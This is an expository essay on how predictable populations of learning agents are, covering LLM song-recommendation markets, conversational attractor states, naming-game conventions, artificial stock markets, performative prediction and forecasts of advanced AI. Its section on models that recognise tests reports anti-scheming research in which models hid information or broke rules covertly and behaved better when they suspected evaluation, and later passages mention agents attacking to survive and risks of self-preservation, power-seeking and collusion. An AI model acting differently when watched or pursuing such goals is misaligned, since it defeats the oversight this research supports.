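A song that leads by luck may lose its lead if later listeners judge for themselves. Hashemi and colleagues looked for this by splitting each world's history in half and measuring how closely the song ranking in each half matched the independent ranking.

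Among people, the match improved in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the language models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues add that a longer run might still have brought a correction.

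The correction was limited even among human participants. Salganik and colleagues found that U stayed roughly constant as participants accumulated, so the worlds were moving towards the independent ranking without their market shares becoming noticeably more alike.

More capable models gave more repeatable results. Hashemi and colleagues divided each model's U by its value in the independent world. The rank correlation between this ratio and the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of performance on many tasks, was about −0.7 under both kinds of influence. Three of the reasoning models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence. The comparison covers only 13 models, and the three highest scorers all used a reasoning stage, so it does not show whether capability or the reasoning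 stage made the difference. Self-correction was not reliable even when unpredictability was lower.

### How far the comparison with people holds

Under weak influence all 13 models were more unpredictable than people. On a measure of how far the shares moved away from those in the independent world, the models averaged nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results only as a rough benchmark, because the two experiments differ in several ways:

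- People listened to music by real bands, while the agents read lyrics that a program had written.
- People downloaded songs for themselves, while the agents recommended songs to others.
- People played as many songs as they liked, and the median participant played one. Every agent had to choose four.
- In the weak-influence experiment people saw a grid of songs and the agents saw a list.

Under weak influence, the choices of the first 30 people in a world predicted later shares poorly, with a correlation of 0.32. But participants in that experiment downloaded an average of 1.2 songs each, so 30 of them would have made about 35 downloads, fewer than one per song, whereas 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations. Some of the difference between people and agents in how well early choices predict later shares is therefore sampling noise.

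Another difference works in the opposite direction. People in the independent group strongly preferred songs near the top of the list, whatever they were, but most models did not. So some of the human herding under strong influence may come from a habit of starting at the top. Hashemi and colleagues suggest listing the least popular songs first, which would separate a preference for popular songs from a preference for songs near the top.

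The makeup of the populations may matter more than any of this. 720 copies of one model probably react to a high count in much the same way, even with different profiles, whereas 700 people differ in how much they care about other people's taste. A population that mixed several models would be a fairer match for a human one, but Hashemi and colleagues did not test one.

### Conversations that end in the same place

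In other experiments, by contrast, language models left to themselves seem to reach the same outcome repeatedly. The best-known case is the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, described in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on tests of the two models. Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025) quotes the card on Claude's "consistent gravitation toward consciousness exploration, existential questioning, and spiritual/mystical themes" in long interactions. The interview with Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God* opens with a line from one of the conversations: "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn".

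*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises the finding as a progression in three stages. Two copies of Claude discuss philosophy, then thank each other, and finally exchange symbols with very few words. According to the paper, over 90 per cent of conversations follow this course. That figure must depend on which behaviour counts as the end state, since talk about consciousness is a much broader category than near-silence with spirals. Ko and Geiping also mention a possible cause proposed by the writer Scott Alexander, which is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone and the small increases add up.

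Ko and Geiping looked for such end states more widely. They had two copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one copy in favour and the other against. They used an embedding to turn each reply into a list of 384 numbers, then subtracted the average for the topic so that the numbers mostly reflected manner rather than subject. Conversations from different models started in a shared region, and each model's conversations then moved towards a region of their own. The pattern was the same when the copies had neutral roles, and selected debates repeated with three different random seeds ended in similar places.

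One of their measures is weaker evidence that the regions are separate than it appears to be. They divide the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Every model's ratio is above 1, which they take as a sign of separation, but the ratio can never be less than 1 and can exceed 1 even when two models' regions are identical. For example, if two models each end at −1 in half of their debates and at +1 in the other half, the average squared distance between their endpoints is 2 and the spread of each is 1, so the ratio is 2. Four of the eight models in the comparison scored below 2, and the highest score, for Gemini Flash, was 4.08.

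The models' conversational habits are better evidence. Another language model rated every reply from 0 to 1 on eight traits. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model (0.33, with Qwen 3.5 next at 0.12). Nemotron nearly always agreed with its partner (0.84), while Grok seldom did (0.12). Knowing which model is talking therefore tells you a good deal about how a debate will sound after 20 turns. It is not known whether the debate would stay that way for 200 turns, as an attractor in the strict sense requires.

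### Unequal pull in mixed pairs

Ko and Geiping also paired different models. They measured how far each model moved from its endpoint in debates with a copy of itself (0) towards its partner's equivalent endpoint (1). GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with an average of 0.67, and Claude Haiku least, with 0.27. The final replies of a mixed pair were on average 24 per cent closer together than the two models' endpoints in debates with themselves. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68 per cent closer, but Grok and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart.

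These movements probably overstate how much a model's partner influences it. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated points scattered around a common centre lie in almost perpendicular directions from it. If endpoints varied from run to run in this way and partners had no effect, the formula would still give a movement of 0.5. It would also place the endpoint to one side of the line between the two models, at a distance of 0.87 of the line's length. The observed sideways distance was about 0.8. A model whose replies vary little would also appear less influenced by its partner than one whose replies vary a lot. Rerunning debates between copies and measuring the "movement" from one run to the next would provide the missing baseline.

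The trait ratings do not have this problem, and they also show models influencing their partners. Models that debated Claude Haiku commented on the conversation more than they did with their own copies, and partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. So the influence seems real, but it is uncertain how unequal it is. A forecaster who knew how both models behave alone could predict roughly which habits would spread, but would still often be wrong about where a mixed conversation would end.

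### Agreeing on a name

A population can also settle on a *convention*, an arbitrary practice that works because everyone follows it, such as driving on the right. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used the *naming game* to study conventions. Two agents picked at random from a population of 24 each choose a letter from a list of ten, shuffled each time. They gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and is not told that it belongs to a larger group.

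In every population, the agents came to agree on a single letter. This happened with four different models and in tests with up to 200 agents, and in three of the models it took no more than 15 rounds. It was therefore highly predictable that the agents would agree, but how predictable the letter was depended on the options. When the list contained the whole alphabet, populations always chose A, which individual agents already preferred overwhelmingly. With ten letters that did not include A, different runs ended with different letters, but some came up much more often than others, and the most common ones varied between models.

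A population can favour one option even when its members seem to have no preference. In a version with only Q and M, agents of the model Llama-3.1-70B chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 first moves, which is compatible with no preference. Yet the populations tended to agree on M. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents react to mixed experiences. An agent that plays M and meets Q, then switches to Q and meets M, returns to M 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the opposite history returns to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third encounter the average probability of choosing M is 56 per cent, and every further success with M reinforces this preference.

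Ashery and colleagues conclude that isolated agents do not readily reveal such a bias. But their table suggests that one could find it by giving a single agent invented histories and recording what it does next. With two letters, each encounter has four possible results, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 histories of five encounters, few enough to test them all. With ten letters there are ten billion histories, so it is easier to run the population.

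Critics objected that such results might be "data leakage", in which models repeat experiments they have read about. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this overlooks the collective bias and the tipping points. Leakage might explain why the models agree, since published naming games usually end in agreement, but it is hard to see how reading about those games would teach a model to favour M over Q.

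### Overturning a convention

Once a population had agreed, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. These committed agents changed little below a certain number, but above it everyone adopted their letter. Mathematical models had predicted such a tipping point between 10 and 40 per cent of the population. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms and conventions* (2024) describes an experiment with people, in which computer-controlled players made up between 15 and 35 per cent of ten groups. Ashery and colleagues give the threshold in that experiment as 25 per cent.

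For language models, the share of committed agents needed to overturn an established letter ranged from 2 per cent with Llama-3-70B (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, a majority, with Llama-2-70B. The share was higher when the population tended to favour the established letter anyway. Llama-3.1 populations that started with the letter they favoured less abandoned it without any committed agents.

So a forecaster could have predicted that a tipping point exists but not where it is. Part of the range in tipping points may come from differences in the test procedure. The tests with Llama-3-70B used 48 agents with a memory of three encounters, while those with the other models used 24 agents with a memory of five, and a shorter memory probably makes a convention easier to overturn.

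### Near-equal options and strong leanings

Most of the apparent conflict between these experiments disappears once each result is assigned to a level of prediction:

| Experiment | Same in nearly every run | Different between runs | The options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing songs | Greater inequality | Which songs win, except at the extremes | Many of similar appeal |
| Models choosing songs | Greater inequality | Which songs win, especially with weaker models | Many of similar appeal |
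| Copies of one model talking | Manner of the final replies | Wording and course of the conversation | Strong habits of the model |
| Naming game, whole alphabet | Agreement, and the letter A | Course of the run | One strong favourite |
| Naming game without A | Agreement | Which letter wins, with some favourites | Weak leanings |

The regime was predictable in every row, but the particular outcome was predictable only where the model already leaned strongly towards one option. The committees of Shimao and colleagues, whose decisions could change with the wording of a question, fit this pattern if the models had no strong leaning on those questions. The naming game is the best evidence for this explanation because it varies the leaning and keeps the rest of the procedure the same. The other rows also differ from one another in task, model and measure.

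The effect of a weak leaning should also depend on whether agents start together or one after another. Suppose all agents make their first choice at once, each choosing M with probability 0.6, and the more popular letter then wins. M wins in about 84 per cent of runs with 24 agents and in more than 99 per cent with 200. The outcome is easier to predict in a larger population because chance differences between agents' choices average out before anyone reacts to them. In the song market, each agent acts after seeing what earlier agents did, so the first few can decide the outcome however many come later. The naming game is closer to the first case, since pairs all over the population start without any history. If this reasoning is right, larger populations should agree on the stronger letter more consistently. Ashery and colleagues could test this with their existing set-up.

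Models also differ in their tendencies, so a forecaster has to know which one is running. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two simulated agents next to each other with little energy left and none to gather. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83 per cent of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku agents never attacked and shared energy in 83 per cent. All the reported percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each model. Five out of six is compatible with a true probability anywhere from 36 to over 99 per cent, so the difference between the two models is clearer than the exact rate for either.

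An agent's first answer may not reveal its leaning. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had groups of three agents diagnose a disease from its symptoms over five rounds, with each agent reading one other agent's answer. If agents only averaged their opinions, a group that started with 40, 50 and 60 per cent confidence in a diagnosis could never exceed 60. But some groups went beyond their starting range. Pokharel and Dantu explain this with an *anchor*, a hidden opinion that keeps pulling an agent whatever its neighbour thinks. At the typical strength they estimate, an anchor at 90 per cent would move an agent from 60 to about 70 in one round.

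They estimated the anchors from two runs of each case and used them to predict the changes of opinion in a third. For Llama-3.1-70B, the predictions explained 44 per cent of the variation on average, compared with about 5 per cent for simpler models without a hidden anchor. For Qwen3-32B, they were no better than those of the simpler models. For gpt-oss-20b, they were much worse than assuming the same average change throughout (R² = −0.94), although the anchors had seemed to fit the original two runs well. With only two runs, chance movements can easily look like a leaning, and this error shows up only when the predictions are tested on the third run.

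## Whether known kinds of behaviour persist when agents and conditions change

Pokharel and Dantu's estimates sometimes failed even on another run of the same case with the same model. Forecasters usually face a harder task, because the population they want to predict differs from the ones they have watched. The repertoire of behaviour seen in past runs can stop applying because the agents start to learn differently, their surroundings change, or they respond to the forecast.

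### Traders who revise their rules

In the Santa Fe artificial stock market, how fast traders learn affects the kind of market they create. *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996) describes 25 simulated traders who divide their money between a safe bond and a share with a fluctuating dividend. Each trader has 100 rules, each combining conditions with a forecast. For example, the condition might be that the price is above its five-period average, and the forecast that the next price plus dividend will be 96 per cent of today's.

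The rules can refer to 12 facts about the market. Six compare the price with the dividend, four compare the price with its past averages, and two never change, so they carry no information. For each fact, a rule requires "yes", requires "no" or ignores it. Traders forecast with the most accurate of their rules whose conditions currently hold, and they want more shares when the forecast is higher. The price settles where total demand equals the number of shares.

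Traders track how accurate each rule has been. From time to time, a genetic algorithm, a procedure modelled on natural selection, replaces a trader's worst rules with altered copies or combinations of better ones. Arthur and colleagues ran the market 25 times at each of two learning speeds, for 250,000 periods per run.

When traders revised their rules about every 1,000 periods, the price quickly approached its *rational-expectations* value, at which the forecast that everyone uses is right on average. Traders held similar beliefs, traded little and stopped using conditions about price trends. When they revised their rules about every 250 periods, temporary bubbles and crashes appeared and trading volume was about three times as high. Traders also kept using conditions about trends, which Arthur and colleagues took as a sign of *technical trading*, or forecasting prices from patterns in past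 prices. The two sets of runs also differed in a few other settings, but changing only the speed of revision gave much the same results.

A rule that predicts a rise will continue can become correct if enough traders buy because of it. When traders revise their rules slowly, most stay close to the rational forecast, and the resulting price pushes anyone who deviates back towards it. If they revise faster, new deviations appear before the market has corrected the old ones, and some of them reinforce one another.

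Bubbles and technical trading can persist even though particular rules stop working. In some early trials, Arthur and colleagues froze the rules of successful traders and returned these traders to the market much later, where they did worse than average. The researchers give no figures for these trials, so it is unclear how large or consistent the effect was.

### A flaw in the mutation step

In *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, Ehrentreich (2002) found that the market's program altered traders' rules in a biased way. When the program altered an entry in a rule, it switched the entry from ignoring a fact to setting a requirement on it, or the reverse, two times in three. Because most entries ignored their fact, the alterations created more requirements than they removed.

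Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 entries are requirements. The program alters 3 per cent of entries, on average 27 ignored facts and 3 requirements. Of these, 18 ignored facts become requirements and 2 requirements disappear. The total rises from 100 to 116 before trading has shown whether any of the new requirements are useful. Faster revision means more alterations, so conditions about trends become more common even if they are useless. The two uninformative facts provide a check, because the bias affects them as well. Only conditions that become more common than those about these two facts are evidence of technical trading.

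Ehrentreich replaced the biased step with one that roughly preserves the average number of requirements, and added a check for contradictory rules. The traders then eventually abandoned all their conditions, however quickly they revised their rules. Technical traders had a slight advantage only at the beginning, before the price reached its equilibrium. These results also undermined the argument in *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*, by Joshi, Parker and Bedau, that each trader earns more by using technical rules whatever the others do, although everyone would earn more if nobody used them.

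Prices still became turbulent in the corrected market, but only with much faster revision:

| Periods between revisions | Version | Excess kurtosis | Trading volume | Runs with clustered volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | original | 0.07 | 0.36 | 44% |
| 1,000 | corrected | 0.00 | 0.24 | 20% |
| 250 | original | 0.32 | 0.71 | 100% |
| 250 | corrected | 0.00 | 0.27 | 40% |
| 20 | corrected | 0.05 | 0.88 | 48% |
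| 1 | corrected | 9.05 | 1.36 | 100% |

(Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and higher when extreme price movements are more common. Volatility is clustered when large movements tend to follow one another.)

The general claim that faster learning makes the market less orderly therefore still held after the correction, but the boundary moved a long way. In the original market, traders used trends when they revised their rules every 250 periods. It would have been wrong to predict the same of traders who differed only in how they altered their rules.

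The disappearance of all conditions is weaker evidence than it seems. Ehrentreich's procedure adds conditions to a trader's rules in proportion to how many they already contain, so once none are left, none can return. Chance losses would therefore eventually remove all conditions even if they made no difference. But when the dividend followed a regular cycle, traders kept using some conditions and predicted prices better as a result, so the procedure does not remove conditions that help a lot. Ehrentreich's later book, *Agent-Based Modeling*, concludes that when selection is weak, evolution cannot guarantee that only the fittest trading rules survive.

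### Changing the incentives

The surroundings can also change while the agents stay the same. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested a theory of how a population's behaviour varies with its incentives, using copies of Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, as the agents. Qian *pre-registered* the test, publishing the predictions and the rules for judging them before running it.

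Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions in a line, numbered 0 to 15. Position 0, the target, gave a bonus γ. A competing reward, scaled by g, rose from zero at the target to a peak of 12g at position 12, then fell. Agents also gained a little by choosing the same position as their neighbours. Qian defines misalignment as the agents' average distance from the target, with no reference to hidden intentions.

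The theory predicts that misalignment is proportional to

V × g / γ,

where V is the variance of the agents' positions. If V stays the same, tripling the bonus should cut misalignment to a third. The formula comes from a theory of selection, which can shift a population's average only if its members differ. Qian therefore decided in advance that the theory would apply only if V was at least 5.31, a quarter of its value for agents spread evenly over the 16 positions.

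None of the nine combinations of incentives met this requirement. In all 72 runs, eight for each combination, the agents gathered in or near one place. V was never higher than 4.85, and its median was zero. The average distances from the target were as follows:

| Peak of the competing reward | Bonus of 2 | Bonus of 6 | Bonus of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8.4 | 11.9 | 10.6 | 0 |
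| 24 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 10.6 |

Every agent went to the target in every run when the bonus was larger than the peak reward, and nearly all populations gathered on or near the peak when it was smaller. Qian describes this as an abrupt switch at the point where the two are equal. That is plausible for agents that can read the payouts in their instructions, but the grid includes no ratio of bonus to peak reward between 0.75 and 2, so the switch could happen anywhere in that range or be gradual.

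Three of the nine combinations had a bonus of about 70 per cent of the peak. In each, one of the eight runs ended near the target while most of the others ended near the peak. The exception was run 5 in all three cases, and most of the other runs also ended in nearly the same positions from one combination to the next. Qian suggests that chance in the agents' early choices may decide which way a population goes, but this repetition points at least partly to the starting arrangement. The run number presumably fixed how the experiment was set up, since Qian could not control the randomness in the model's answers. A forecaster who knew the setup might therefore have predicted which population would go to the target.

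### Why Qian retired the law

Qian calls the law "retired, not falsified", because it applies only to populations that stay spread out, and these did not. Two earlier experiments with a much smaller language model had also failed to test it. In one, the effect of the incentives was too weak to distinguish from noise, and in the other the agents stayed scattered almost evenly and did not respond to the incentives. Under the pre-registered rules, this experiment could answer the question only if at least six combinations fell within the theory's range, and too few did.

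This is a fair verdict on the mathematics, but a law can't be used for forecasting until someone finds a population it applies to. Such populations may exist. Qian mentions rewarding exploration or giving agents different objectives to keep them from behaving alike. Mixing several models might also work, since twenty copies of one model are likely to respond to the same payouts in much the same way.

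Qian also concludes that interventions on such populations either switch them from one attractor to another or do nothing. With a bonus of 6 and a peak of 8.4, raising γ by 0.5 did not bring the agents closer to the target, while lowering g by 0.5 brought all of them to it in all eight runs. But raising γ added only half a point to the bonus, whereas lowering g cut the peak by six points, from 8.4 to 2.4. A fairer comparison would change both payouts by the same number of points. Qian labels this part of the analysis exploratory.

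### How much of the past to use

If the surroundings keep changing, old observations can make a forecast worse. In *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment*, Hübler and Pines studied a simulated forecaster whose surroundings follow a simple chaotic rule with a slowly drifting parameter. The forecaster fits a curve to recent observations. It needs enough of them to keep noise from distorting the curve, but if it uses too many, the curve describes a rule that no longer holds.

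Their formulas imply that when the rule drifts twice as fast, the best number of observations falls by slightly more than half, and the best number of model parameters falls by about 18 per cent. When the rule changes quickly, a forecaster therefore does better with only recent observations and a somewhat simpler model, even if the full record is available. But a short record is likely to miss rare kinds of behaviour, which limits how well the forecaster can learn a repertoire.

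### The Lucas critique

People may also change their behaviour because of what a forecaster or government does. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect. This argument is known as the *Lucas critique*.

For example, suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation matches people's expectations, and half a point lower for every point by which inflation exceeds them. Under an old policy, inflation varied around 2 per cent and people expected 2 per cent. An economist studying that period finds that 3 per cent inflation goes with 4.5 per cent unemployment, and calculates that 6 per cent inflation would bring unemployment down to 3 per cent. If the government permanently raises inflation to 6 per cent, people come to expect it.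 Unemployment then returns to 5 per cent, while inflation remains at 6 per cent.

The estimated relationship correctly described the past, but it failed because it treated expectations as fixed. Lucas proposed modelling the causes of people's decisions, such as their preferences and available technology, and working out how they would respond to a new policy. This helps only if those causes stay the same and people respond as the model assumes. For a population of learners, the modeller would also need to know how they revise their beliefs, and the artificial stock market shows that even a small change in how they do this can matter.

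### Forecasts that change their target

A prediction is *performative* if using it changes what it predicts. If a navigation service forecasts a traffic jam and drivers avoid the road, the jam may never form. El Farol's customers can make a published attendance forecast wrong in the same way. A forecast can also help cause the event it predicts, as when a warning that a bank will fail makes depositors withdraw their money.

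Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study several forecasters who influence the same outcome. Suppose they all predict a price from two indicators, with weight p on the first and 1 − p on the second. In the model, the more weight the forecasters put on an indicator, the more the price moves against it. Their total influence, L, could represent how much capital a group of hedge funds controls.

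A set of forecasting models is *performatively stable* if each model is the best available for the data that all of them together produce. Piliouras and Yu prove that forecasters reach such a set if they learn slowly enough and their learning rates are not too different. How slowly they must learn depends on their influence. The proof also requires that each forecaster start with some weight on every indicator and that no indicator be an exact combination of the others, and it excludes certain borderline cases.

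Their second theorem covers two indicators that do not overlap too strongly and forecasters who share one learning rate. Whatever that rate is, learning becomes Li–Yorke chaotic once L exceeds some limit. The theorems are consistent because a sufficiently small learning rate is safe for any given amount of influence, but how small it must be depends on that amount. Forecasters whose learning has been stable for years could become unstable because more forecasters have joined them.

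The limit is easy to calculate in the example that Piliouras and Yu simulate. The stable weight on the first indicator is 0.7. If all the forecasters start with the same weight, it then changes by exactly the same rule as the share of commuters on the first of two roads, with b = 0.7 and

a = 20η(1 + L),

where η is the learning rate. As with the commuters, the steady state is stable only if a is below about 9.5. With a learning rate of 0.05, this allows a total influence of about 8.5. Halving the rate raises the limit to about 18. In the simulation with a rate of 0.05 and an influence of 14, the weight moved irregularly, even when the forecasters had only noisy estimates of their errors.

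The chaos theorem, like the theorem for commuters, does not show that typical runs are hard to forecast. Its proof considers only forecasters who start out identical, so it gives little information about a varied group. The result about averages also carries over. The weight in this example averages 0.7 in the long run whether or not it settles down, so a forecast of that average is correct on both sides of the boundary.

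Forecasters can also act to make their surroundings easier to predict. In a second part of their study, Hübler and Pines let their forecaster push the chaotic system towards a pattern of its choice, which greatly reduced its errors. With two such forecasters, the result could be chaos, or one could impose a pattern while the other predicted it. This division of roles lasted longest when the imposed pattern was complicated but not quite chaotic. The predicting forecaster could easily override a simpler pattern, and it soon tried to take control if the pattern was chaotic, because chaos was so hard to predict.

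### Models that recognise a test

Observation can change behaviour even if nobody publishes a forecast. *Evaluation awareness* is a language model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, and OpenAI examined it in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's model o3.

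After the training, however, the models mentioned a possible test more often in their written reasoning. The researchers found causal evidence that recognising a test made covert actions less likely and failing to recognise one made them more likely. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published at the end of the same month, reports that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common when researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test.

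An invented example shows how much recognising tests could distort a measurement. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tests it recognises and 10 per cent of those it does not. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 2.8 per cent. If a later version recognises 95 per cent, the measured rate falls to about 1.5 per cent, although the model behaves as before in situations it takes to be real. If it takes all ordinary use to be real, the true rate in ordinary use is still 10 per cent.

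A model can behave differently in tests without reasoning about them. Selection alone produced this difference in Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped copying themselves when tested. Whether the difference comes from reasoning or selection, repeating the same test gives a more precise estimate of behaviour in that test but does not remove the bias. To detect the bias, researchers have to vary the cues that reveal a test while keeping the task the same.

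### Limits that do not depend on the agents

Defenders of pattern prediction can reply that some regularities come from constraints rather than habits. People cannot spend more than they have or can borrow, and programs cannot do more computation than their hardware allows. Attendance at El Farol cannot exceed 100, the total number of customers, however they learn. These limits hold even if the agents or their incentives change, and even if everyone has read the forecast.

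In another part of the pre-registered test, Qian had agents bet against one another on three coin tosses, which have eight equally likely outcomes. Each agent knew something about the tosses, and those who bet on the right outcome shared the pool. According to the theory, if one agent knows two tosses and another knows one, the first agent's wealth should on average double relative to the second's each round. More precisely, the difference in their growth rates should equal the difference in the information implied by their stated probabilities. The largest deviation from this was 0.046, just within the permitted 0.05. For comparison, knowing one toss is worth ln 2, about 0.69.

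The theory also predicts that a group that pools its information cannot grow faster than eightfold per round, and no group did. But this prediction would have held for any agents. Qian calculates growth by comparing the probability that a group gives to the true outcome with the one in eight it would have by guessing, and no probability can be more than 1.

The rule about differences does depend on how well calibrated the agents are. Suppose an agent says it is 90 per cent sure of each toss but is right only 70 per cent of the time. Its stated probabilities imply an information advantage of 0.37 over someone who knows nothing, but its wealth would shrink relative to that person's at a rate of about 0.07 per round. Qian's agents followed the rule because their stated probabilities were nearly accurate, and a less well-calibrated model might not.

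A budget also restricts the total much more than how it is divided. In a longer betting market, the agents' shares of the pool always added up to one, and the best-informed agent ended with at least 99.9 per cent of it in all five runs. Two agents with identical information should have finished with equal shares, but in two of the four runs that Qian could score, one had a much larger share than the other. Each tended to stake everything on a few outcomes, so one unlucky bet could permanently reduce its share.

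To find out which regularities will last, researchers can write them down and then change one thing at a time. They can first replace the agents with ones that choose at random within the same budget. A pattern that remains does not require learning, while one that disappears probably does. They can then try agents that learn by a different rule, move the incentives outside the range already tested, or publish the forecast to half the populations and compare the two halves.

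A behaviour that persists through one such change may not persist through another. El Farol's average attendance persisted when zero-intelligence agents replaced the original ones, but not when Fogel and colleagues used agents with evolving formulas. Each test also needs many runs. In three of Qian's nine combinations, all eight populations reached the target, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 37 per cent.

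## What can be anticipated about advanced AI systems

A fixed budget or number of seats constrains a population whatever its members are like, which helps forecasters predict its behaviour. They can also base predictions on what the members are trying to achieve. This is especially useful for AI systems that outperform people, because a forecaster may know such a system's task without being able to work out how the system will do it.

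In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, used chess to explain how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. He cannot predict Garry Kasparov's moves. His best guess is the move he himself thinks is best, and he would guess the same move for a weaker grandmaster in the same position. But if the two grandmasters play each other, he expects Kasparov to win. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore means expecting the game to end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won, without knowing which one.

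Chess ratings put numbers on this kind of forecast. By the usual formula, a player whose rating is D points above the opponent's scores on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The formula needs no information about openings or tactics.

In a later discussion of the essay, *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a reader objected that coins are not intelligent, yet we can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads without being able to predict each toss. But a win by Kasparov is predictable for a different reason, as the effects of interference show. If a cheat turns over 50 tails in 1,000 tosses, the final count of heads is 50 higher, because later tosses do not make up for it. If someone forces Kasparov to play one weak move, he chooses his later moves to repair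 the damage and will often still win. Attendance at El Farol is more like the chess game, since customers react to a crowded week by staying away, although none of them is aiming for an attendance of 60.

The chess argument holds only if the goal is known and the player is able enough to overcome any obstacles. The player must also know what counts as a win. Chess players always do, but an agent may misunderstand how people will judge its work.

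### Many agents and unknown goals

If Kasparov plays an exact copy of himself, his ability gives neither side an advantage. The winner therefore becomes harder to predict as rivals become closer in ability. Agents may also have goals that they cannot all reach. Each of the 100 customers at El Farol wants a seat on an uncrowded night, but there are only 60 seats, however capable the customers are.

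Many agents that share a goal and can coordinate may behave like one strong player, in which case the argument applies to the group. If their goals differ, the result may be one none of them wanted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) mentions two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other and drove the price of a biology textbook up to about 24 million dollars. Both sellers presumably wanted a profitable price, but knowing this would not have helped anyone predict the price the programs reached.

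Even when agents' goals are unknown, a forecaster can predict that they will tend to seek money, information and continued operation, because these are useful for nearly any purpose. Hammond and colleagues include power-seeking and self-preservation among the goals that groups of advanced agents might develop. This reasoning gives little indication of which agents will gain resources or when, and it is weak for agents that can easily finish their task without more resources.

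### Steady scores and sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar contrast between predictable results and unpredictable details in language models. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside the model), so they can forecast a model's loss before building it. Particular abilities may appear much more suddenly. On three-digit addition, a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters was right about 8 per cent of the time, and the version with 175 billion about 80 per cent.

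Ganguli and colleagues argued that the smooth improvement in overall performance as models grow encourages companies to invest in larger ones, while the sudden appearance of specific abilities makes it hard to foresee what those models will do. People can also type anything into a language model, so its developers cannot test every use before release.

Part of the jump in addition scores comes from marking only whole answers as correct. If an answer has three digits and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q³. Raising q from 0.43 to 0.93 then raises the score from 8 to 80 per cent. A forecaster who counted correct digits would have had more warning, but would first have had to decide that addition was worth measuring.

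Broad measures have stayed fairly predictable since then. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one capabilities index. The best model scored 150 on this index in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, puts the pace at about 15 points a year. Starting from GPT-5's score, that pace gives 166 for September 2026, one point below the actual score.

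Such a forecast can fail if the pace of progress changes. The same page estimates that progress became about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. Extending that earlier trend from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 would have given a forecast of only about 153 for September 2026. Even a perfect forecast of the index would not have let developers predict that some models would learn to recognise tests, or what a large group of agents would do with tasks they could not complete.

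### A list of failures from 2025

One way to test foresight about such behaviour is to compare an incident with a list written earlier. Hammond and colleagues, a group of more than 40 researchers, described three ways in which systems of many AI agents can fail and seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

| Kind | What it means |
|---|---|
| *Failure modes* | |
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to work together |
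| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people do not want them to |
| *Risk factors* | |
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not |
| Network effects | Small changes in the agents or their connections greatly change the group's behaviour |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours undesirable behaviour |
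| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another produce feedback loops, cycles or chaos |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or they make credible threats |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Large numbers of agents create new methods and targets of attack |

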